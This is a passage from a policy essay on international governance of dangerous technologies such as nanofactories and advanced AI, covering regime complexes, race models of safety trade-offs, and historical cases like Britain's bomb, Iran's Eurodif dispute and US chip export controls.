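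In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) described the existing climate arrangements as a "regime complex", a loosely coupled set of separate regimes with no overall authority. They expected it to last, and thought it could be more flexible and adaptable than any comprehensive regime that governments were likely to accept. They considered this flexibility most useful when governments differ widely in what they want and can do.

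Their claim has two limits. First, a regime complex has to meet certain standards, such as having clear, consistent rules based on good science and someone accountable for them. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, the climate arrangements did not meet the standards. Accountability may be the hardest to achieve, since Widerberg and Pattberg (2017), in *Accountability Challenges in the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, found that the usual methods of holding one kind of organisation to account do not work well on a complex of many organisations. Second, Keohane conceded in his 2010 lecture on the subject that the best possible comprehensive regime would be better than a regime complex. He recommended regime complexes as a way to "make the best of a bad situation", so his argument does not rule out a single body if governments could agree on a good one.

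Cihon and colleagues treated centralisation as a matter of degree and drew lessons for AI from trade, environmental and other regimes. They found arguments for and against centralising.

| Consideration | Favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules |
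| Cost and participation | One body | Poorer states and campaign groups cannot afford to attend dozens of meetings |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several | A large institution takes years to set up, is hard to reform, and does more harm if it fails |
| Breadth against depth | Several | Strict rules keep important states out, and rules weak enough for everyone achieve less |
| Choice of forum | Depends on design | Campaigners got a landmine ban by moving to a new forum, but rich states moved talks on patents and copyright to suit themselves |
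| Coordination | Depends on design | One body avoids conflicting rules; separate bodies can learn to cooperate, though trade treaties took decades to come together |

They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They therefore recommended waiting and watching whether existing bodies contradicted one another, cooperated and filled the gaps. Waiting is sensible if there is time, but anyone who accepts CRN's estimate that a new institution takes twenty years to set up cannot wait for very clear evidence that the existing ones have failed.

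Cihon and colleagues also noted that a set of separate institutions fails completely only if every one of them fails. This helps when their work overlaps. If two independent inspectors check the same places and each misses one illegal laboratory in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if each inspector covers a different country, a laboratory that one of them misses goes undetected. The best argument for several regimes therefore supports having several authorities watch the same places, not dividing the world into separate territories.

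### Limits on a single body

Supporters of one administration can reply that its founders would limit its powers, as national constitutions limit the powers of governments. These limits help, but each has a drawback.

The founders could divide the signing key into seven shares and require any five to approve a design. A faction would then have to win over five key-holders to get a weapon approved, which is much harder than bribing one technician, but with only three it could block every approval in the world.

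Supermajority votes involve the same trade-off. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, any group with slightly more than a third can block it. Weighted voting, which the satellite consortium Intelsat used, changes only who belongs to that group. A deadlock over approving a missile is harmless because nobody builds the missile, but a deadlock over raiding an illegal factory leaves the factory running. It would make sense to require a large majority to approve dangerous designs but let a small panel order an emergency raid, with the order lapsing unless the members soon confirmed it. However, a corrupt panel could do a great deal of harm in a few days if arms production doubled every hour.

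The administration's mandate could be limited to the most dangerous step. For AI, a proposal in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post would have one project that only trained the most powerful models and tested them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt and sell the models, so the central project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. This resembles the world licensing office that CRN may have had in mind. The proposal's proponent admitted that more work was needed to show that anyone could keep the project within those limits, and Caplan's environmental agency illustrates how mandates tend to grow.

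Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, among other remedies, for institutions that cannot adapt. Under such a clause, the administration would lose its authority unless its members renewed it, say every ten years. For nanofactories the threat of expiry might not be credible. CRN's factories would not run without the network, so letting the administration lapse could shut down most of the world's manufacturing. Members might well renew a bad administration rather than risk that. Its officials might also refuse to hand over the keys. Hadshar and Davidson had the same worry about a central AGI project, and had seen no plan that came close to resolving it.

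### What "trustworthy" would have to mean

CRN called for a "trustworthy" administration. Good officials are not enough, because they retire, and the people who replace them may be worse. The word is more useful if it describes things that an outsider can check, such as these:

- The administration publishes a record of every design it approves, and independent engineers test factories at random to confirm that they will build nothing else.
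- Inspectors whom it neither appoints nor pays regularly count its unrestricted factories.
- No single state's citizens hold enough shares of the key to approve a design, and auditors sometimes try to get a signature with too few shares.
- An outside court has overruled it, and it obeyed.
- It has ruled against the states that pay most of its budget.
- The members have dismissed a director, and the director left.

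The first three could be in place when the administration opened. The others take years to establish, so a new body could not be fully trustworthy in this sense however well its founders designed it, which is a reason to start it early with small powers. A published record would help outsiders catch abuses, but the administration could hardly publish working plans for dangerous products, and the designs it kept secret would most need checking.

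Even an administration that passed all these tests would need enough force to stop a violator. Suppose, with invented figures, that four states have military strengths of 40, 30, 20 and 10. To stop any one of them by itself, the administration would need a strength of more than 40, say 45. It would then be stronger than any single state, but the four together would have 100 and could still overthrow it. If the administration fell under the influence of the strongest state, however, the two would have 85 against the other three's 60. And if it could double its strength every hour with its own factories, it would outgrow all four states combined in about seventy minutes.

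The founders could avoid this by giving the administration no forces and having the members enforce its decisions. It could not then conquer anyone, but it could do little about a powerful member that the others were unwilling to fight. This problem was already dividing the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when they argued over whether a great power could veto its own punishment. The administration could probably deal with a small country's illegal factory, but large countries would be harder to stop, and they are the most likely to have the laboratories for a secret programme.

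## How competition between programmes lowers safety

Competition between separate regimes may increase the risk each one takes, because precautions take time and a programme that skips them can finish before a more careful rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* to show how far this could go. They had AI in mind, but thought the model could apply to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first.

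### How a lead buys safety

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

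A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking does not pay as long as

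s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the second team would take fewer precautions and overtake it, while being less careful would add risk without any benefit. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At that enmity, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose, because the second team could win with safety just under 0.3. Winning would give the second team a payoff of just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader finish.

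### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. On average, n teams divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the expected gap between the best team and the second best is µ/(n + 1). With µ = 1, the average lead is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The smaller the lead, the fewer precautions the leader can take and still win. A larger µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

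The risk also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result. When each team knows only its own capabilities, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so adding teams can reduce the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%. When capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will both cut corners.

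Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for a real technology, so these percentages are not forecasts, but the direction of each effect is more useful. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number, and that joint projects would also reduce enmity. An international administration that everyone joined would leave one team with no rivals. But an administration that only inspected separate programmes might make their capabilities public, which could make a close race more dangerous, according to the model.

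### Luck and the option of waiting

In this model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with one in which a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6, and almost always when it is 30. Decisiveness is likely to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when engineers are improving a design they already understand.

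More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since programmes gain little by skimping on safety if the result is mostly luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualified the warning about information. Publishing capabilities alarms states that discover they are close but calms those that discover they are far apart. In a case they plotted with enmity of 0.9, publicity was riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness was above about 6. An inspectorate that publishes its findings may therefore reduce risk while a technology is immature but increase it later.

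They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example if both states run dangerous tests along the way. This made matters worse, because a state that controls only part of the risk gains less by being careful.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reached a different result about close races in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, states can deploy a technology at once or wait until they have learned to use it more safely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back until it catches up, and catching up raises the risk. But if the states are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it will deploy a technology it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can compete without deploying so early. Whether sharing knowledge with a lagging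 state makes everyone safer therefore depends on how hostile and capable that state is.

Safety research can also increase danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that two states refuse to deploy a weapon with a 40% chance of causing a disaster and use a weaker one with a 5% chance. If researchers reduce the stronger weapon's risk to 20%, both states may deploy it, which would put them in more danger than before. A body that spread safety research among rivals would need to watch for this. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggested that the leading state could instead share other discoveries with a state that is behind, in return for it giving up one kind of technology. They found that such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

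### Whether the race is worth winning

A state has no reason to race if it expects to regret winning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, made this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Americans who want their country to race for ASI usually say that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accepted this for the sake of argument and drew three conclusions from it:

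- A nuclear-armed rival that saw its deterrent about to become useless might attack before the project was finished.
- Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. It would also be more likely, because progress fast enough to leave every rival behind would leave little time to develop controls.
- If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

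Katzke and Futerman thought artificial superintelligence presented a "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at p can expect 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing. Restraint is better if p is above one in nine, or about 11%, so even quite unreliable inspections might provide enough trust.

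The payoffs are only illustrative, though, and the answer depends heavily on them. Katzke and Futerman assumed that states fear nothing more than being at a rival's mercy. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, and nothing else changes, a state has to be about 58% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. They could reply that a race between both sides would be nearly as bad, in which case its payoff should fall too. But if racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. They also gave an example of a government that would race because it believes there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise.

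Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combined the two approaches. Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than a complete defeat, whereas this model does. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plotted, their formulas give these results:

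| Cost of disaster, as a multiple of the benefit of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect the other to do |

The lower threshold drops to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the benefit of a safe victory. When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

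Roussel and colleagues concluded that a moratorium on ASI could be in a state's own interest. This is slightly stronger than their model supports, because two states that "pause" in it are still competing, and one eventually wins without any risk. Such a pause looks more like slow, perfectly safe development than a ban. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

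RAND, an American research organisation, has published related work. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also combined the two kinds of dilemma in one model and included states' beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that conditions for cooperation could arise once the model included shared risks that build up over time. Much of the disagreement among these models is therefore about how bad governments think a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

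### When weapons factories copy themselves

In most of these models, the race ends when somebody wins, but Mark Gubrud expected it to continue after several states had the technology. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he thought several countries would probably achieve molecular manufacturing at about the same time, and doubted that any would get far enough ahead to disarm all the others.

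Gubrud supposed that the machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A state that started its build-up one generation late would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage, and an hour's delay would make it sixteen to one. He thought that an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. At Drexler's slower rate of 10,000 seconds per copy, the disadvantage would be only about 1.3 to one after an hour's delay, but still about twenty to one after half a day's.

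The build-up would slow when the states ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours. A late starter with equal resources would then catch up, so the leader would have a reason to attack while it was still ahead. Equal forces would also be dangerous, because an attacker could strike everywhere at once in the oceans and in orbit, where the two sides' weapons would be mixed together. The victim would have less time to respond as these places became more crowded.

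This argument against having several armed programmes is stronger than the one from the race models, because it applies even if every programme has finished safely. But it depends on production speeds far beyond those of any existing industry. AI software can be copied in minutes, but each running copy needs chips, and nobody can double the world's supply of chips in an hour. Gubrud himself thought that states could prolong nuclear deterrence by building and hiding more warheads. He concluded that the world would ultimately need "an integrated international security system", but expected arms control to be prone to collapse if countries kept threatening one another.

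### Two races based on mistakes

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely for fear that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards, but hardly anyone else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

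Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict that a team with no rival left would slow down. The Americans did not slow down, partly because they were still at war with Japan and had already spent a great deal of money. Other motives may keep a programme going after the race that started it has ended.

There is less evidence that the race to build an atomic bomb made the Americans careless. Edward Teller, one of the physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists did the calculations before the test and found this improbable, though some of Teller's colleagues remained worried until the test.

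Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States greatly increased its spending. The increase fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so greater enmity would explain it equally well.

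The "missile gap" was a simpler error. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

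Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to this mistaken belief. That can explain the first 40 missiles, but the programme again continued after the fear that started it had gone. The United States had more than a thousand missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning that the belief was wrong.

Both cases also show a limit to the finding that ignorance is safest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it could fall in and how likely each value is. The Americans did not know their rival's capability and badly overestimated it, which made them hurry. Knowing the real numbers would probably have calmed them at first, as Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect when two states are far apart in capability. They contrast this with Sputnik, the satellite whose 1957 launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly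 ahead in space and prompted the Americans to launch their own within four months. They also cite South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race, though few of its neighbours could have joined one.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Khrushchev's boast suggests an objection to the whole subject, which is that people who warn of a race may start it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's book chapter "The most dangerous fiction: the rhetoric and reality of the AI race". Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a government that sees a 20% chance of its rival holding back should hold back too. If alarming speeches reduce its estimate to 5%, it should race. Its rival will then have a good reason to race as well, and the speeches will have come true even if they were false when politicians made them.

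Defenders of the race models can reply that keeping quiet about a race would not remove the incentives to race. Gubrud thought that separate armed forces within reach of each other could produce an arms race even without ill will. The rival programme is also sometimes real, as when German physicists began work on uranium in 1939. Scientists who kept quiet about that work would have been betting that it would fail. Describing a race also does not always encourage one, since Katzke and Futerman described theirs to argue against it.

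The objection is most persuasive when nobody can check claims about a rival. In 1957 the Americans had few ways to count Soviet missiles, so they based their estimates on boasts and guesses. They corrected those estimates after their satellites began returning photographs in 1960. International inspectors might have corrected them sooner, but only if the Soviet Union had let them in, and Khrushchev was relying on the Americans not knowing how few missiles he had.

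## How restricted access leads others to build their own

The race models assume a fixed number of teams. Restricting access can increase that number, because people who cannot take part in one programme may start another.

Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, warned of this in a November 2002 report on nanotechnology, according to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002). He was also a director of the Foresight Institute, so he hoped the technology would succeed. In a revised version, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), he argued that a ban on building only the final machines would leave most of the preparatory research legal and drive the last stage underground. A ban broad enough to cover that research would also cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for in either case, since laboratories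 often make their own scanning tunnelling microscopes. Like Vandermolen after him, he feared that a ban would leave the countries that obeyed it defenceless, and he thought this could happen even if the ban stopped 99.999% of the research.

Reynolds considered military secrecy less dangerous than a ban, since at least one responsible government would have the technology, but he expected secrecy to push research underground too. America's experience with atomic secrets was discouraging. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information was secret from the moment anybody thought of it. In 1953 a leading scientist from the wartime bomb project told the Atomic Energy Commission that he had been doing weapons calculations in his own laboratory, and asked for a safe to keep them in. Because he no longer had a security clearance, doing the calculations was illegal.

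CRN went further in 2003, arguing that a second programme would be easier than the first because the first would have proved that a nanofactory could work and the tools for building one would have become cheaper. The second would also be more dangerous, since people who had started it to escape CRN's restrictions would have no reason to restrict their own machines. CRN therefore wanted the first programme to share its factories so widely that hardly anyone would want a second.

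Reynolds was worried about researchers who could not do their work, while CRN was worried about countries that could not get the product. A free supply of locked nanofactories might satisfy a country that wanted clean water, but it would not help a scientist who wanted to study the fabricators or a general who wanted missiles.

### A decision rule

CRN's argument can be put as a rule. A state stays in the shared system if

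(chance that access is honoured) × (value of access) > (chance of success) × (value of its own programme) − cost − expected penalties.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values access at 100 and is 90% sure of getting it. A successful programme of its own would be worth 150, because nobody could cut the state off and the programme might also produce weapons. The programme has a 60% chance of success, costs 30 and brings expected penalties of 10.

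| Change | Shared system | Own programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 50 | Stay |
| Trust falls to 40% | 40 | 50 | Build |
| Trust recovers to 60% | 60 | 50 | Stay |
| Cost then halves to 15 | 60 | 65 | Build |
| Expected penalties then double to 20 | 60 | 55 | Stay |

At the original cost of building its own programme, the state would leave once its trust in the administration fell below 50%. If that cost falls as tools improve, the administration will gradually lose members even if it keeps its promises as well as before. To keep them, it has to make membership more valuable or leaving more painful.

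The rule does not account for a state that stays in the system and builds in secret. At the starting point, such a state would have access worth 90 and a programme worth 50 if it went undetected, assuming the two benefits simply add up. Even if discovery would end its access, the state would gain on average from cheating as long as the chance of discovery was below about 56%. Inspectors are therefore still needed when access is shared generously.

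### Britain's bomb

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both sides decided to end it, as the British Academy's *Chronology* records. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which stopped the sharing. Andrew Brown notes in a chapter on the period that the act made passing on restricted data punishable by death. In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five other ministers secretly authorised work on a British weapon, and Britain tested one in October 1952.

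The programme had begun before the Act was passed, so the Act did not cause it. Attlee told colleagues in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. By September, officials were making contingency plans to produce plutonium, and in December a cabinet committee authorised a reactor to make it. Congress passed the Act eight months later.

In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, won the argument, insisting that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Dalton and Cripps were not at the meeting in January 1947, and *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, says their absence was no coincidence.

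The ministers wanted a reliable deterrent as well as prestige. NATO was still more than two years away, and Margaret Gowing, the official historian, judged that Britain could be sure of an atomic deterrent only by making one. Continued American cooperation might have persuaded the ministers to accept a smaller programme. But nobody had offered them a bomb under British command, so access had always been worth much less to them than building their own. The Act probably hastened the political decision but slowed the engineering, because British scientists had to work out for themselves what the Americans already knew.

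Building the bomb also helped Britain regain access. Eisenhower agreed in October 1957 to seek a change in the law, and Congress made the change in June 1958, after Britain had exploded a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, had given the Americans another reason to want British help. Even so, another government could reasonably have concluded that the United States shared its secrets with countries that could already build the weapons without them. A British Academy commentary lists influence with the United States among Britain's later reasons for keeping its weapons.

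### Iran and Eurodif

Eurodif was a French-led company that enriched uranium in southern France for reactors in several countries. In the mid-1970s the Shah of Iran lent about $1 billion towards the plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake, which entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. Iran never received any fuel from it. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home rather than rely on foreign suppliers.

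Their account leaves out Iran's part in the failure. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped paying and asked for its money back. When it changed its mind and asked for fuel in the 1980s, France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute at the end of 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest, but Iran did not get the fuel.

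Iran had by then begun enrichment research in secret. It started around 1985, during a war in which Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops, and it bought centrifuge designs from the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The war and the wish for a possible weapon explain the programme better than a dispute over reactor fuel, which does not account for the secrecy or for the weapons-related work that international inspectors later concluded Iran had carried out before the end of 2003. The Eurodif dispute was probably more a justification for the programme than a cause of it.

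The episode made later offers of shared access less attractive. In 2005 Russia proposed a joint enrichment venture on Russian soil, but Iran would not give up enrichment at home for it. Other governments suspected that Iran wanted the option of a weapon, and they may well have been right. But Iran could also point out that it had once owned part of a foreign plant and received no enriched uranium from it. An international administration would face the same difficulty whenever a member had a revolution or a quarrel with the host country. To be trusted, it would have to keep supplying governments that its leading members disliked.

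### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. They planned to use a European rocket, Europa, but it failed repeatedly and its backers cancelled it in 1973. That left the United States, which would launch the satellites only if France and Germany treated them as experiments and did not sell a service that competed with Intelsat, which American interests dominated. American rockets put them into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

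In July 1973, before Symphonie was launched, European governments approved a new rocket, Ariane. France pressed hardest for it and paid most of the cost. France had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1965, and the Europa programme dated from the early 1960s, so the idea predated the American conditions. But after Europa's failures, West Germany was inclined to buy launches from the Americans, which was cheaper and more reliable. The conditions weakened the case for doing so just when European governments might have given up on building their own rocket.

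Ariane first flew in December 1979. It launched a satellite for Intelsat in 1983, and by the mid-1980s it was carrying about half of the world's commercial satellites. The United States had helped create a competitor in the launch business by trying to protect Intelsat's position in satellite communications.

Sharing would have been more likely to work here than in the other three cases. The Europeans wanted to sell telephone and television links, and the United States could have let them do so at little risk to itself. Some French officials would still have wanted a rocket for national independence, but they would have found it much harder to get the other governments to help pay for it.

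### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. It said it wanted to keep China from using them for weapons and surveillance.

China had long wanted its own chip industry. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund of about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 it adopted a target of meeting 70% of its own demand for chips by 2025. In 2021 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, still supplied only about a sixth of the chips the country used, according to the research firm IC Insights. The United States had also restricted two Chinese telecommunications companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, which showed Beijing that its chip supplies could be cut off.

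Purchases of chip-making equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to the trade association SEMI, although some of this was stockpiling in case of further bans. In May 2024 the government set up a third investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies had not. Chinese AI companies had preferred chips from the American company Nvidia because they were faster and came with software that engineers already knew. When these companies could no longer buy Nvidia's best chips, they had a reason to accept Huawei's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang was campaigning against the controls, but nobody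 disputes that the share had collapsed.

The American ban on selling AI chips to China increased demand for a Chinese alternative, while the ban on selling chipmaking machinery limited how many chips China could produce. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Later that year, TechInsights took apart some of Huawei's best AI chips and found components from Taiwan and South Korea. Under the decision rule, the chip ban made access less valuable, and the machinery ban made a Chinese programme more expensive and less likely to succeed. The relative size of these effects may change over time, because Chinese companies are also learning to make the machinery.

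The United States later relaxed some of the restrictions, letting Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in the summer of 2025. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its rules to permit them in January 2026. But Chinese officials had already begun telling companies not to buy the H20. A supplier that has cut a customer off once can do it again, so the customer has less reason to rely on resumed sales than on the original supply.

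Even without the controls, China would have tried to build advanced chips, as it had been doing since at least 2014. The controls made the effort larger and more urgent, and led private companies to join it. They may also have kept China behind for several years, which was their purpose. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within those years could think the controls worthwhile even if they lead to a completely independent Chinese chip industry.

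### Pressure that worked

South Korea and Taiwan had stronger reasons than most countries to want nuclear weapons, and the United States persuaded both to stop. South Korea began weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. It planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, but dropped the purchase by early 1976, when the United States threatened its reactor financing and the alliance. Taiwan began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It promised to stop in the 1970s, then quietly resumed. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with evidence of the program, and the United States made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

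Neither country responded to American restrictions by rushing to build a bomb on its own. Both relied on the United States for their defence, so building a bomb might have left them less safe if it ended the alliance. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Taiwan later gave up more by signing a civil nuclear agreement with the United States that barred it from making nuclear fuel.

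In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller used data on countries from 1950 to 2000 to study American sanctions. He found that sanctions since the late 1970s had not stopped weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions had deterred leaders with much to lose from starting them. Only isolated governments went ahead, and sanctions failed against them, so the policy looks useless if one counts only the sanctions actually imposed.

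The Brown University profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. One possible cause of the decline is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear energy. But Miller also found that countries were more likely to abstain the more they depended on the United States, which the treaty alone would not explain. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found his evidence on sanctions convincing.

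South Korea and Taiwan do not quite fit the finding that sanctions fail against existing programmes. Miller's argument may explain why. Both began their programmes before Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, and once it was credible, they had too much to lose. Britain also depended heavily on the United States in 1946, but American officials only argued against its plans and had no sanctions laws to back them up.

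### Aid that may have spread weapons

For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. These findings count against the claim that refusing access drives countries to build bombs, since one would then expect civil nuclear aid to discourage them.

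Cause and effect could run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civil agreements, since they provide both training and an innocent explanation for buying equipment. The kind of help matters too. Matthew Kroenig, one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), had in his own research linked the spread of weapons to "sensitive" assistance, such as help making the material for a bomb, which is a much narrower category than Fuhrmann's. If that narrower category is the one that matters, suppliers could keep training reactor operators while withholding enrichment technology.

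Miller came back to the subject in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), and found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among the countries that did seek them, those with power programmes had not been significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepted that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier. But he thought that political effects tended to cancel this out, for two reasons:

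- Power programmes are easy to watch. They involve regular purchases from foreign companies, they give intelligence agencies reactors and scientists to observe, and they usually come with inspections.
- They make sanctions more expensive for the country that incurs them.

He called his evidence for these explanations preliminary. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a real effect could also be too small to reach statistical significance.

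Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, many of which left a country with trained people and little need for further help. Miller counted countries that were generating nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so, and a power station can tie its owner to foreign suppliers for decades. In the invented example, the state at 60% trust, with the original cost of 30, expects 60 from sharing. Training that raises its chance of success from 60% to 70% makes its own programme worth 65, so it builds. If the help also makes it dependent enough to double its expected penalties to 20, its own programme is worth only 55, so it keeps sharing.

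### When denial backfires, and when sharing does

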